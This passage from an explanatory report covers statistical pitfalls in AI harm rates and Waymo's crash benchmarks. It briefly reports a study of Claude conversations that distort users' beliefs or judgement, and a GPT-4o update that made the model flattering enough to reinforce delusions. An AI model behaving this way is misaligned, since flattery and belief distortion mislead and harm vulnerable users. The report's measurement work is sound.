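| Test suite | 50% | 25.5 | 20.75 | −19% |
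| Year 1 use | 10% | 5.9 | 5.35 | −9% |
| Year 2 use | 3% | 2.47 | 2.66 | +7% |

The new version causes fewer harms only if high-risk chats make up more than about 4.8% of use. Which of the three mixes to use as the reference depends on the question. Year 2 use is best for judging whether the update reduced harm among current users. An analyst following a trend over several years should keep the same mix throughout, because changing it each year would again confuse changes in risk with changes in the mix of cases.

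Developers often test every new model on a fixed suite of prompts, so a shift in the public's use of the chatbot cannot change the score. But designers have good reason to include a larger share of dangerous prompts than real use contains, since a suite with realistic proportions would need thousands of ordinary prompts to find a few failures. In the table, a suite that is half high-risk prompts shows a 19% improvement for an update that harms current users more often. The developer could fix this by publishing results for each group and weighting them by the groups' shares of real use. That would still not account for kinds of use that did not exist when the designers wrote the prompts, or for differences between test prompts and real conversations.

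### When the overall rate is the right one

Adjusting for mix can also be a mistake. *Causal inference* gives a textbook example of a drug that appears to reduce survival among all patients but increases it among men and among women. The results for each sex are the better guide, because the drug can't change a patient's sex. The example then keeps the same numbers but relabels the two groups as patients with high and low blood pressure *after* treatment, which the drug affects. If the drug affects survival by changing blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure removes some of the effect the doctor wants to measure, so the overall figure is the better guide.

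Simpson made the same point in 1951. As Keiding and Clayton recount, he used the same numbers in two examples. The first is a medical trial, where the results for each sex give the right answer. The second is a pack of cards that a baby has played with, dirtying some cards more than others, and the question is whether red cards are more likely than black ones to be court cards. The total gives the sensible answer in this case, while grouping the cards by cleanliness creates a false association.

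The same numbers can therefore call for adjustment in one case and not in another. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) concludes that no statistical test can settle whether to adjust, because the choice depends on outside knowledge about what causes what. Not everyone accepts a causal account of the paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aris Spanos treats it as a sign that the statistical model doesn't fit the data. But whether a product has become safer is a causal question, so Arah's conclusion is hard to avoid.

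The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved that if an action makes an event more likely in every group without changing the groups' sizes, it must make the event more likely overall. An update that made both kinds of chat 20% more dangerous could therefore have halved the chatbot's harm rate only if it also changed what people used the chatbot for. The analyst needs to find out what changed the mix.

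If the mix changed because millions of students began to use the chatbot for homework, the developer did nothing to protect people in crisis. The standardised rate is then the better measure of safety, and it rose by 20%.

The developer may instead have caused the shift, for example by sending users in crisis to human counsellors. In that case the smaller share of high-risk chats is part of the safety measure's effect, and holding the mix fixed would leave that part out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the net effect, so she should not compare only women who didn't become pregnant. A chemist designing a safer pill would want the effect of the chemical alone.

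Even when the developer caused the shift, the company's overall rate is incomplete, because it leaves out what happened to the people who went elsewhere. Suppose the chatbot still has 10 million chats in year 2, but the developer has turned away 700,000 high-risk ones and gained as many ordinary ones. The chatbot's own harms fall from 5,900 to 2,964. The total depends on how dangerous the alternative is:

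| Where the 700,000 chats go | Harms per 10,000 there | Harms there | Total, including the chatbot's 2,964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained counsellors | 5 | 350 | 3,314 |
| A rival as risky as the chatbot was in year 1 | 50 | 3,500 | 6,464 |
| A less careful rival | 100 | 7,000 | 9,964 |

The company would publish the same rate of 2.96 in all three cases. Turning these users away reduces total harm only if they come to harm less than about 42 times per 10,000 chats wherever they go instead. Before claiming the shift as a safety improvement, the company should follow up a sample of the people it redirected, or at least show that they reached the counsellors. For a user in crisis who still talks to the chatbot, the relevant figure is the rate for high-risk chats, which rose from 50 to 60.

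Disagreements over whether to adjust for case mix are sometimes about responsibility more than cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recall that in 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and comparisons within departments showed a small bias in women's favour. The investigators adjusted for applicants' choice of department because they did not consider it unfair treatment by the university. A critic who blamed the university for offering too few places in the subjects women chose could reasonably have objected to that adjustment. Similarly, how much credit a developer deserves for a safer mix of cases depends partly on whether it is responsible for who uses its product.

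### When the mix changes inside a group

A group's rate can also change because the mix of cases within it changes. Suppose high-risk chats include moderate cases, with 40 harms per 10,000, and acute ones, with 90. If a fifth of these chats are acute, the group's rate is 50. If the developer sends many moderate cases to counsellors and the acute share doubles to two fifths, the rate rises to 60. Neither kind of case has become more dangerous, yet standardising on only two groups would show an increase in risk.

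Hospitals face this problem when they compare treatments. Lipsitch and colleagues explain that hospital care can appear to increase the risk of death if doctors admit the sickest patients first, and can appear more beneficial than it is if beds are so scarce that doctors admit mainly patients with good prospects. They recommend adjusting for how ill patients were beforehand but warn that outbreak records often lack this information. An AI company has an advantage if it has kept its old conversations, because it can reread them and classify them by severity.

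*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies such a check to real AI data. It samples more than 500,000 interactions on which users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had given feedback, and looks for conversations that could disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs or judgement. The share of such conversations rose over time. The subjects in which they were most common also became more common, but the rates rose within those subjects too, so the change in mix alone does not explain the increase.

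The shift between subjects therefore can't explain the whole rise. The mix may still have changed within each subject, because more vulnerable people started to give feedback or because users became more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. *Who's in Charge?* cannot distinguish between these explanations. A random sample of all conversations would remove the first, since it would not depend on who chooses to give feedback. To separate greater vulnerability from greater openness, researchers would need information about users from outside their chats, such as answers to a repeated survey.

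## Choosing groups to compare and handling small numbers

Age worked well for grouping Covid-19 patients because it strongly predicted death, the records gave it for all patients as well as for those who died, and the disease could not change it. A good variable for grouping AI harms has the same properties. **It predicts harm, it is recorded in the same way in the numerator and the denominator, and its value is settled before anyone knows the outcome.** The table applies these tests to the main candidates.

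| Candidate | Does it predict harm? | Do records give it for both harms and use? | Is it settled before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's age | Yes | Often only as users declare it | Yes |
| User's vulnerability | Strongly | Only if users reveal it | Not if the product can worsen it |
| Type of task | Strongly | In company logs, less often in news reports | Usually |
| Degree of autonomy | Yes, since an agent that can make payments can lose money | In company logs | Yes |
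| Language | If safeguards work less well in some languages | Usually | Yes |
| Product and model version | Yes | Products usually, versions rarely | Yes |
| Severity of harm | It describes the harm itself | For harms only | No |

Severity doesn't work for grouping conversations because a conversation has no severity until harm has happened, so there is no count of conversations at each severity level to divide by. An analyst can still count severe harms per million conversations. Model version passes the tests if the logs record it, but comparing rates within one version leaves out any improvement that comes from replacing the model. Vulnerability is safer to use if the company judges it from a user's first conversations, before the chatbot has had much time to affect it.

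A group's rate can also be wrong if membership is recorded differently in the numerator and the denominator. US death certificates, for example, sometimes misstate race, so statisticians multiply each group's deaths by a correction ratio before dividing by its population, as Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues describe in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*.

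Children who lie about their age cause the same problem for AI companies. Suppose a million children use a chatbot, half of them sign up as adults, and news reports give the true ages of the 50 who come to harm. Dividing those 50 by the 500,000 users registered as children gives a rate of 100 per million, when the true rate is 50. If the company then introduces reliable age checks, the apparent rate halves even though children are no safer.

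### What a missing field costs

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC, another public collection, and 47 from the AIID. The researchers recorded the kind of harm and the main failure behind each incident, but not the country, the company or how the incident came to light.

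Reports in Jiao and colleagues' data rose sharply from about 2020 and faster still after 2022. The records don't give the country, so an analyst can't distinguish more harm in the same countries from coverage of new ones. With that information, an analyst could check whether the rise also appears in places whose press covered AI closely throughout, and could compare it with the number of children online there. Jiao and colleagues themselves warn against reading their figures as global. The records also omit company names, so nobody can match incidents to a product's user numbers. One product can generate many incidents, so a hundred reports might reflect a hundred faulty products or a single one.

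Someone could still add the country, since each record keeps a source link or a short summary. Finding the right denominator is harder. In 2023 pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so its number of underage users doesn't measure their exposure. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Jiao and colleagues want future reports to state whether the child used the system or was only depicted. That would at least separate the harms that need different denominators.

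People must also agree on which incidents belong in which group. When two researchers independently classified 150 of the incidents, their agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. When the boundaries between groups are this uncertain, a new rule or classifier can easily move cases from one group to another.

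### When cases move between groups

Moving borderline cases between groups can improve every group's figures without helping anyone. Suppose doctors class 100 cancer patients as early-stage and 100 as late-stage. Sixteen of the early group die (16%) and 70 of the late group die (70%). Then better scans reveal that 20 of the early patients, including 8 of the 16 who die, have cancer that has already spread, so doctors reclassify them as late-stage. The early group now has 8 deaths among 80 patients (10%), and the late group has 78 among 120 (65%). Both death rates have fallen, but the same 86 people die.

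This is called stage migration, or the Will Rogers phenomenon. The second name comes from a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Feinstein and colleagues (1985), in *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, found it in lung cancer. Patients first treated in 1977 had better six-month survival at every stage than patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964, but the later group had also received many new kinds of scan. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which scans cannot change, survival in the two periods was similar.

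An AI company can produce the same effect with a new classifier that relabels some mild incidents as serious. In an invented example, 1,000 incidents include 100 borderline ones that cost the victim $1,000 each. The new classifier changes the label on these 100 from minor to serious.

| | Old classifier: incidents | Old classifier: average loss | New classifier: incidents | New classifier: average loss |
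|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | $200 | 800 | $100 |
| Serious | 100 | $9,000 | 200 | $5,000 |
| **All** | 1,000 | $1,080 | 1,000 | $1,080 |

The average loss falls by half among minor incidents and by 44% among serious ones, although every victim loses as much as before. The number of serious incidents doubles. Someone could therefore use the same change to claim that serious incidents are becoming less costly or to warn that they are becoming more common.

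Migration also distorts standardised rates. In year 1 of the earlier chatbot example, the rates were 1 harm per 10,000 ordinary chats (90% of use) and 50 per 10,000 high-risk ones. Suppose a new classifier moves borderline chats from the ordinary group to the high-risk one. These chats make up 5% of all use and lead to 10 harms per 10,000. Both groups' rates fall, to 0.47 for ordinary chats and 37 for high-risk ones. Applying these rates to the old mix gives 4.1 harms per 10,000 instead of 5.9, a 31% fall caused entirely by relabelling.

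The overall rate stays at 5.9, so it provides a check. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a recent article on lung surgery, likewise notes that stage migration cannot affect survival across a whole group of patients. The check can miss other errors, though. In Feinstein's data, overall survival rose too, partly because doctors had begun to count the six months from an earlier point in the disease.

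A language model rates the severity of incidents in MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and the tracker's developers have repeatedly revised the rating system after spot checks. These revisions can improve accuracy, but they create false trends unless the latest version also rates the older incidents. Analysts can also group incidents by facts that don't depend on a classifier, such as the amount of money lost or whether the victim went to hospital.

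### The cost of small groups

The cases in narrower groups are more alike, but each group has fewer harms. A company with 40 recorded harms that divides its users into four age bands, five languages and two levels of autonomy has 40 groups, with an average of one harm in each.

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If harms occur independently at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. The usual 95% intervals are calculated from that distribution. The table's multipliers come from the State of Indiana's *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* for the first three rows and from Kochanek and colleagues for the last.

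| Harms counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 |

Dividing these limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. If harms fall from 10 to 5 while use stays the same, the intervals overlap widely, so the fall could easily be due to chance. A fall from 50 to 25 is much more convincing, because the interval for 25 (16.2 to 36.9) lies just below the interval for 50. Kochanek and colleagues warn that overlap is a cautious test. For example, the intervals for 40 and 20 overlap slightly, but the difference would be statistically significant in a direct test.

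The US National Center for Health Statistics replaces any death rate based on fewer than 10 deaths with an asterisk, and hides rates whose 95% confidence interval is wider than 160% of the rate. If the same minimum of 10 applied to AI harms, a company with one harm in each of 40 groups could not publish any of the 40 rates.

A group with no harms at all needs a different calculation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who reported operations with no complications and might have taken this to mean no risk. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

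**upper 95% limit on the risk = 3 / n, when no harm has occurred in n trials (for n above about 30)**

Suppose an AI agent has issued 60,000 refunds and never paid the wrong person. The upper limit on its error rate is 3 / 60,000, or one error in 20,000 refunds. If the company expects to issue 10 million refunds next year, this record is consistent with up to 500 wrong payments. The limit holds only if the company would have noticed any error. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to one in 10,000.

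Adding the upper limits from many small groups overstates the upper limit for the groups combined. If a hundred groups each have no harms, the upper limit for each is three harms, and these limits add up to 300. But the combined record also contains no harms, so its upper limit is three.

Partial pooling is a better way to estimate rates for small groups. It moves each group's rate towards the average for all groups, furthest where the group has least data. Suppose the overall rate is 20 harms per million conversations, and the analyst gives that average the weight of 200,000 extra conversations, which would contain 4 harms. A Welsh-language group with no harms in 50,000 conversations then has an estimated rate of 4 / 250,000, or 16 per million. The rate for a Spanish-language group with 50 harms in 5 million conversations barely changes, from 10 per million to 10.4. The analyst can choose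 the weight by looking at how much the larger groups differ from one another, and give the average little weight if they differ greatly.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends using outside information in this way. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and that reporting an upper limit to be conservative can backfire when someone uses the limit in later calculations.

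Pooling can hide the danger to a small group, so a group of children should be pooled with other groups of children. Pooling can also create a false trend. If a group's true rate stays at 100 per million while its use grows from 50,000 conversations to 500,000, the pooled estimate rises from 36 to 77 per million because the group's own data get more weight. So a company that publishes pooled rates should also publish the raw counts.

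### What grouping cannot fix

Even large, well-chosen groups can differ in ways that nobody recorded. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two voice agents that offer financial advice and look equally risky, although only one has strong output filters and human oversight. Grouping products by type would put the two together, so the group's rate would rise if the less protected product gained customers.

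Grouping doesn't correct for changes in detection within a group. If a company stops following up complaints from teenagers, their recorded harm rate can fall even when actual harm hasn't, and standardising by age carries that error into the overall rate.

Past rates are also weak evidence about catastrophes that have not happened yet. Three years without one cannot rule out an annual chance of 63%, because even at that level there is a 5% chance of getting through all three years. Counting uses instead of years doesn't help much. If people have had a trillion conversations with AI without a catastrophe, the rule of three still allows for three catastrophes in the next trillion.

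Both calculations assume the risk stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a single model release can change it, and cites Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Incident records that predate such a model can't show how often people would misuse it.

Rare disasters can also account for most of the expected loss even when none appear in the data. Suppose the 1,000 incidents in the table above, with their average loss of $1,080, came from a system in which one incident in 10,000 costs $100 million. Such disasters add $10,000 to the expected loss per incident, but there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 incidents includes none of them. The recorded average would then be about a tenth of the expected loss.

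According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers of American nuclear power stations were rating accident risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite having very little data, partly because of their engineers and on-site inspections. For AI, the corresponding evidence would come from testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards directly, and a falling rate of ordinary incidents cannot replace it.

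### Harms with a shared cause

Poisson intervals assume that each harm happens independently of the others, so they are too narrow when one event harms several people. Kegler (2007), in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*, gives a simple correction. It estimates the variance of the count by squaring the number of victims in each event and adding up the squares, instead of using the total number of victims as the usual method does.

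In his example, 25 murder-suicides killed 31 people under 21. Nineteen incidents had one such victim and six had two, so the variance is 19 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 43 instead of 31, which makes the interval about 19% wider. In simulations with up to four victims per incident, the uncorrected "95%" intervals contained the true rate as little as 85% of the time.

AI products can share a cause on a much larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 one of them, OpenAI, made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then reversed the change a week later after users found it reinforced people's delusions. A flaw like that can reach every product built on the model at once.

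Suppose a company records 100 harms in one year, of which 60 are unrelated to each other and 40 come from a single faulty update. The next year there is no faulty update, and it records 60 harms. The usual intervals are about 82 to 122 for the first year and 47 to 77 for the second, so the fall looks statistically significant. With Kegler's correction, the variance in the first year is 60 + 40², or 1,660, and the interval runs from 45 to 222. The fall may mean only that the company was lucky to avoid a bad update. Even the wider interval is rough, because one event is little evidence of how large the next might be.

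Shared models also make agreement between products less convincing. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as N correlated ones:

**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)**

In one experiment, ten copies of a small language model answered questions about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies hardly raised that number. If ten products built on one model all report falling harm rates, they may likewise provide little more evidence than one product would.

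Models from different companies are only partly independent. Across models from four developers, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differ. As models improve, their failures could therefore become rarer but more likely to happen together.

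Choosing models for their differences reduces the problem somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models that produce text in different ways. Answering by majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups selected without regard to those differences.

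All four studies measure wrong answers, and harms may be less correlated than wrong answers because they also depend on each model's users and safeguards. A company that publishes a harm rate can reduce the uncertainty by stating how many separate faults caused the harms and how many people each fault affected. Outsiders could then apply Kegler's correction.

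## Driverless cars: crash rates with known mileage

Harm rates are easier to check for driverless taxis than for any other AI system. Miles driven are a good measure of exposure, federal rules require companies to report crashes, and police records provide a crash rate for human drivers as a comparison. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes its mileage by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

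| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's totals imply that its cars had three serious crashes where average human drivers would have had 58. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper limit is 85% below the benchmark. That interval is calculated as if crashes were independent, but one software fault can affect the whole fleet. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over a single fault, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable one.

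### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo tries to count the same events for its own cars and for human drivers. It counts a crash involving one of its cars as an injury crash if its report to the regulator mentions an alleged injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car, and a human driver's crash as one if police recorded an injury. For serious injuries, it uses police reports for both groups. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, since police data don't count such vehicles either.

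The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both drivers' miles are in the denominator. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure as the comparison for Waymo would understate the human rate by 44%.

Waymo then makes two corrections that raise human drivers' injury-crash rate. The first accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. A federal study estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo does not apply this correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

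The other correction is a form of standardisation. Robotaxis work mostly in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often, so Waymo reweights the human rate to match where its own cars drive. Waymo (2025) reports in its data release notes that the change raised the human benchmarks by 18% to 29%, with the largest increase for injury crashes.

The next table shows the June 2026 injury figures without these corrections. It assumes that reweighting still raises the benchmark by 29%, as it did in data up to July 2024.

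| Injury benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without reweighting by location | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

Both corrections are sensible but inexact. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit its cities. Human drivers also crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Without either correction, the reduction is still about two thirds.

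### Empty cars and freeway miles

When a driverless car has no passenger, a crash can injure only people outside it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify federal reports on automated cars from every company that files them. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 44% of those with a passenger on board caused an injury, compared with 14% of those without.

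Those shares suggest that driverless cars would have had about 1.6 times as many injury crashes if every car had carried a passenger. Applying that factor to Waymo's current rate would cut its reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 72%. This estimate is rough because Jang's data include only 80 crashes with passengers, and paid trips may follow different routes from empty ones. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the difference.

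Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets, which made sense while its driverless cars stayed off freeways. The cars now drive on freeways, and the June 2026 recall concerned cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have published separate human benchmarks for freeways. Waymo's safety page does not use them yet because, the company says, it has too few freeway miles to compare.

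Waymo also doesn't state on the page whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. If they do, some of those miles are easier than the ones the benchmark covers. The error is probably small so far. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and, least favourably for Waymo, human drivers never had an injury crash there, the fair benchmark would be 3.39 and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. But the error will grow as Waymo's freeway service expands, unless the company reports the two kinds of road separately.

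### An outside check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) first had to define which crashes were comparable, because companies had reported even trivial scrapes to the regulator, while human drivers usually report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage.

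Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* describes how three researchers filtered 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents. They removed incidents on private property, incidents during manual driving and events that were not really crashes, leaving 736. All three then read every report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police, and at least two had to agree. Of the 736 crashes, 159 (22%) met that standard or might have met it.

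Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159 and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, for 50. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so only its crash rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. Jang gave a language model a similar written standard and found that 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes met it, while IIHS's unrounded figure was 21.6%. If the number of Waymo's driverless crashes that met the standard rose in the same proportion, Waymo's reduction would be 61%.

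Other definitions change the share much more. Across five of them, Jang classed between 12% and 36% of crashes from 2021 to 2024 as reportable. Definitions that count any towed vehicle are especially misleading, because robotaxi companies tow a car whenever it can't resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was.

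One of Jang's checks does not require mileage data. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% below the human rate and its rate of being rear-ended was 40% below. That leaves 9% and 60% of the human rates, a ratio of 15 per 100, which is close to Jang's figure. Both studies use the same federal reports, so errors in those reports could affect both results, but a wrong mileage figure could not have produced this pattern.

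### Why San Francisco looks so different

The IIHS results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, which would produce about two crashes at the average human rate.

San Francisco is harder to explain, since Waymo's page shows a 90% reduction there, the largest reduction among its five cities. Most of the conflict probably arises because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes, while the IIHS figure also includes crashes that damaged only property. The two sources' results for injury crashes alone are close. IIHS found 81% fewer across all four cities, and Waymo's analysis of its first 56.7 million miles found 79% fewer.

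According to Waymo's release notes, California's police records systematically undercount crashes that damage property but injure no one, which makes human drivers look safer. In an invented example, human drivers have 2 injury crashes and 6 damage-only crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi has 2.4 crashes of both kinds together. The robotaxi's crash rate is 70% lower. If the police record every injury crash but only a quarter of the damage-only crashes, the recorded human rate drops to 3.5 and the robotaxi's rate appears only 31% lower.

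That explanation is incomplete, because Los Angeles is also in California and shows a 71% reduction. San Francisco's police may record even fewer minor crashes than Los Angeles's. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the city's figure. A weakness in Waymo's driving there could also contribute, although there is no sign of one in the injury data.

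Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main page in June 2025, citing the problem in California. The reason is sound, and Waymo kept the figures in its downloadable files, though a sceptic could point out that the company does less well on this outcome.

The IIHS comparison may understate Waymo's overall advantage. It counts every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported. If that were true of the crashes in this comparison, the human rate would be 8.12 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 84%. The true reduction is probably between 68% and 84%, since many unreported crashes are too minor to count in this comparison.

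### Moving miles between cities

Waymo's own injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
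| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| **All** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

If miles shift from one city to another, the percentage reduction can therefore change while Waymo's crash rate stays almost the same. The following table shows the effect of moving 50 million miles between Phoenix and San Francisco, with every city's rates held fixed.

| Where the miles are | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
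|---|---|---|---|
| As driven | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50 million moved from San Francisco to Phoenix | 0.65 | 2.90 | 77% |
| 50 million moved from Phoenix to San Francisco | 0.69 | 4.65 | 85% |

A company that went from the second row to the third could announce that its advantage over human drivers had grown from 77% to 85%, even though its cars were crashing slightly more often per mile and no street had become safer. The percentage correctly estimates how many crashes Waymo avoids compared with human drivers on the same streets, but Waymo's own crash rate with a fixed mix of cities is the better measure of whether its cars are improving.

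The human benchmark also changes over time within a city. For San Francisco, Waymo's figures put the human injury rate at 7.47 in the edition through December 2025, 7.25 in the edition through March 2026, and 6.71 in the June edition. Waymo reweights the human rate by where its cars drive, so expansion into quieter parts of the Bay Area would lower it. Between the December and June editions, Waymo's own San Francisco rate fell 13%, from 0.77 to 0.67, but its reduction relative to the benchmark stayed at about 90% because the benchmark fell too.

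### Whether Waymo's own rate is falling

Waymo's published rates cover all its driverless miles to date, so several years of older driving dilute any recent change. Subtracting the December 2025 edition's totals from the June 2026 edition's isolates the first half of 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. They leave out Atlanta, which had no published rates in the December edition, and assume Waymo has not reclassified many older crashes.

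| Four cities | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles (millions) | 170.7 | 92.0 | |
| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 | |
| **Per million miles** | 0.71 | 0.59 | −18% |
| Airbag crashes | 48 | 30 | |
| **Per million miles** | 0.28 | 0.33 | +16% |

The change in cities does not explain the fall in injury crashes. Waymo drove a larger share of the new miles in Los Angeles, where its injury rate is highest. At each city's earlier rate, the new miles would have produced about 69 injury crashes rather than the actual 54.

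But the airbag rate rose over the same months, and airbag deployments are harder to miss than minor injuries. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. Waymo's data are strong evidence that its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, but they don't yet show that the cars became safer in 2026.

Late information could also change the newest figures. A person may report an injury weeks after a crash, and Waymo's notes describe one crash that was counted as an injury crash only after the company filed a revised report. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries. It has to request these reports, and it marks a case "unknown" until the report arrives. The implied number of serious crashes was three in both December and June, but some of the missing police reports could raise it.

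### The reporting rule that changed in June 2025

All these counts depend on the Standing General Order, a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first, they had to report any driverless-car crash that caused property damage, however minor, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

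An amendment narrowed the rule from 16 June 2025, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. Companies must still report the worst crashes within five days. For driverless cars, these are crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, require a tow or hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They report other crashes monthly, and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

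- The damage is likely to exceed $1,000.
- No other vehicle was involved.
- The driverless car hit another vehicle or an object.

The crashes that no longer need a report are mostly ones in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes little property damage. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 crashes in 100 million miles. Of these, 400 are of this kind, and 120 of the rest injure someone or set off an airbag. The fleet reports 10 crashes per million miles under the old rule and 6 under the new one, a 40% fall with no change in safety. The rate of injury and airbag crashes is 1.2 per million miles under both rules, so an analyst can compare that rate before and after the rule change.

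After the change, Waymo stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers, because no data on human drivers follow the same asymmetric rule. It kept the injury and airbag comparisons. The airbag comparison is more reliable across the change because, as NHTSA describes the rule, a company might not have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its car, someone complains of pain but doesn't go to hospital, and the damage is under $1,000. Waymo expects every injury crash to remain reportable, though, and repairs to its expensive sensors will bring the damage in many minor crashes above $1,000.

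The amendment can lower the number of records even more than the number of crashes. Before it, several companies might have to report the same crash, and they had to file updates at set intervals even when they had nothing new. The 1,692 records that IIHS examined described only 977 incidents, so someone who counted records as crashes could see a drop of up to 42% just from the end of duplicate filing.

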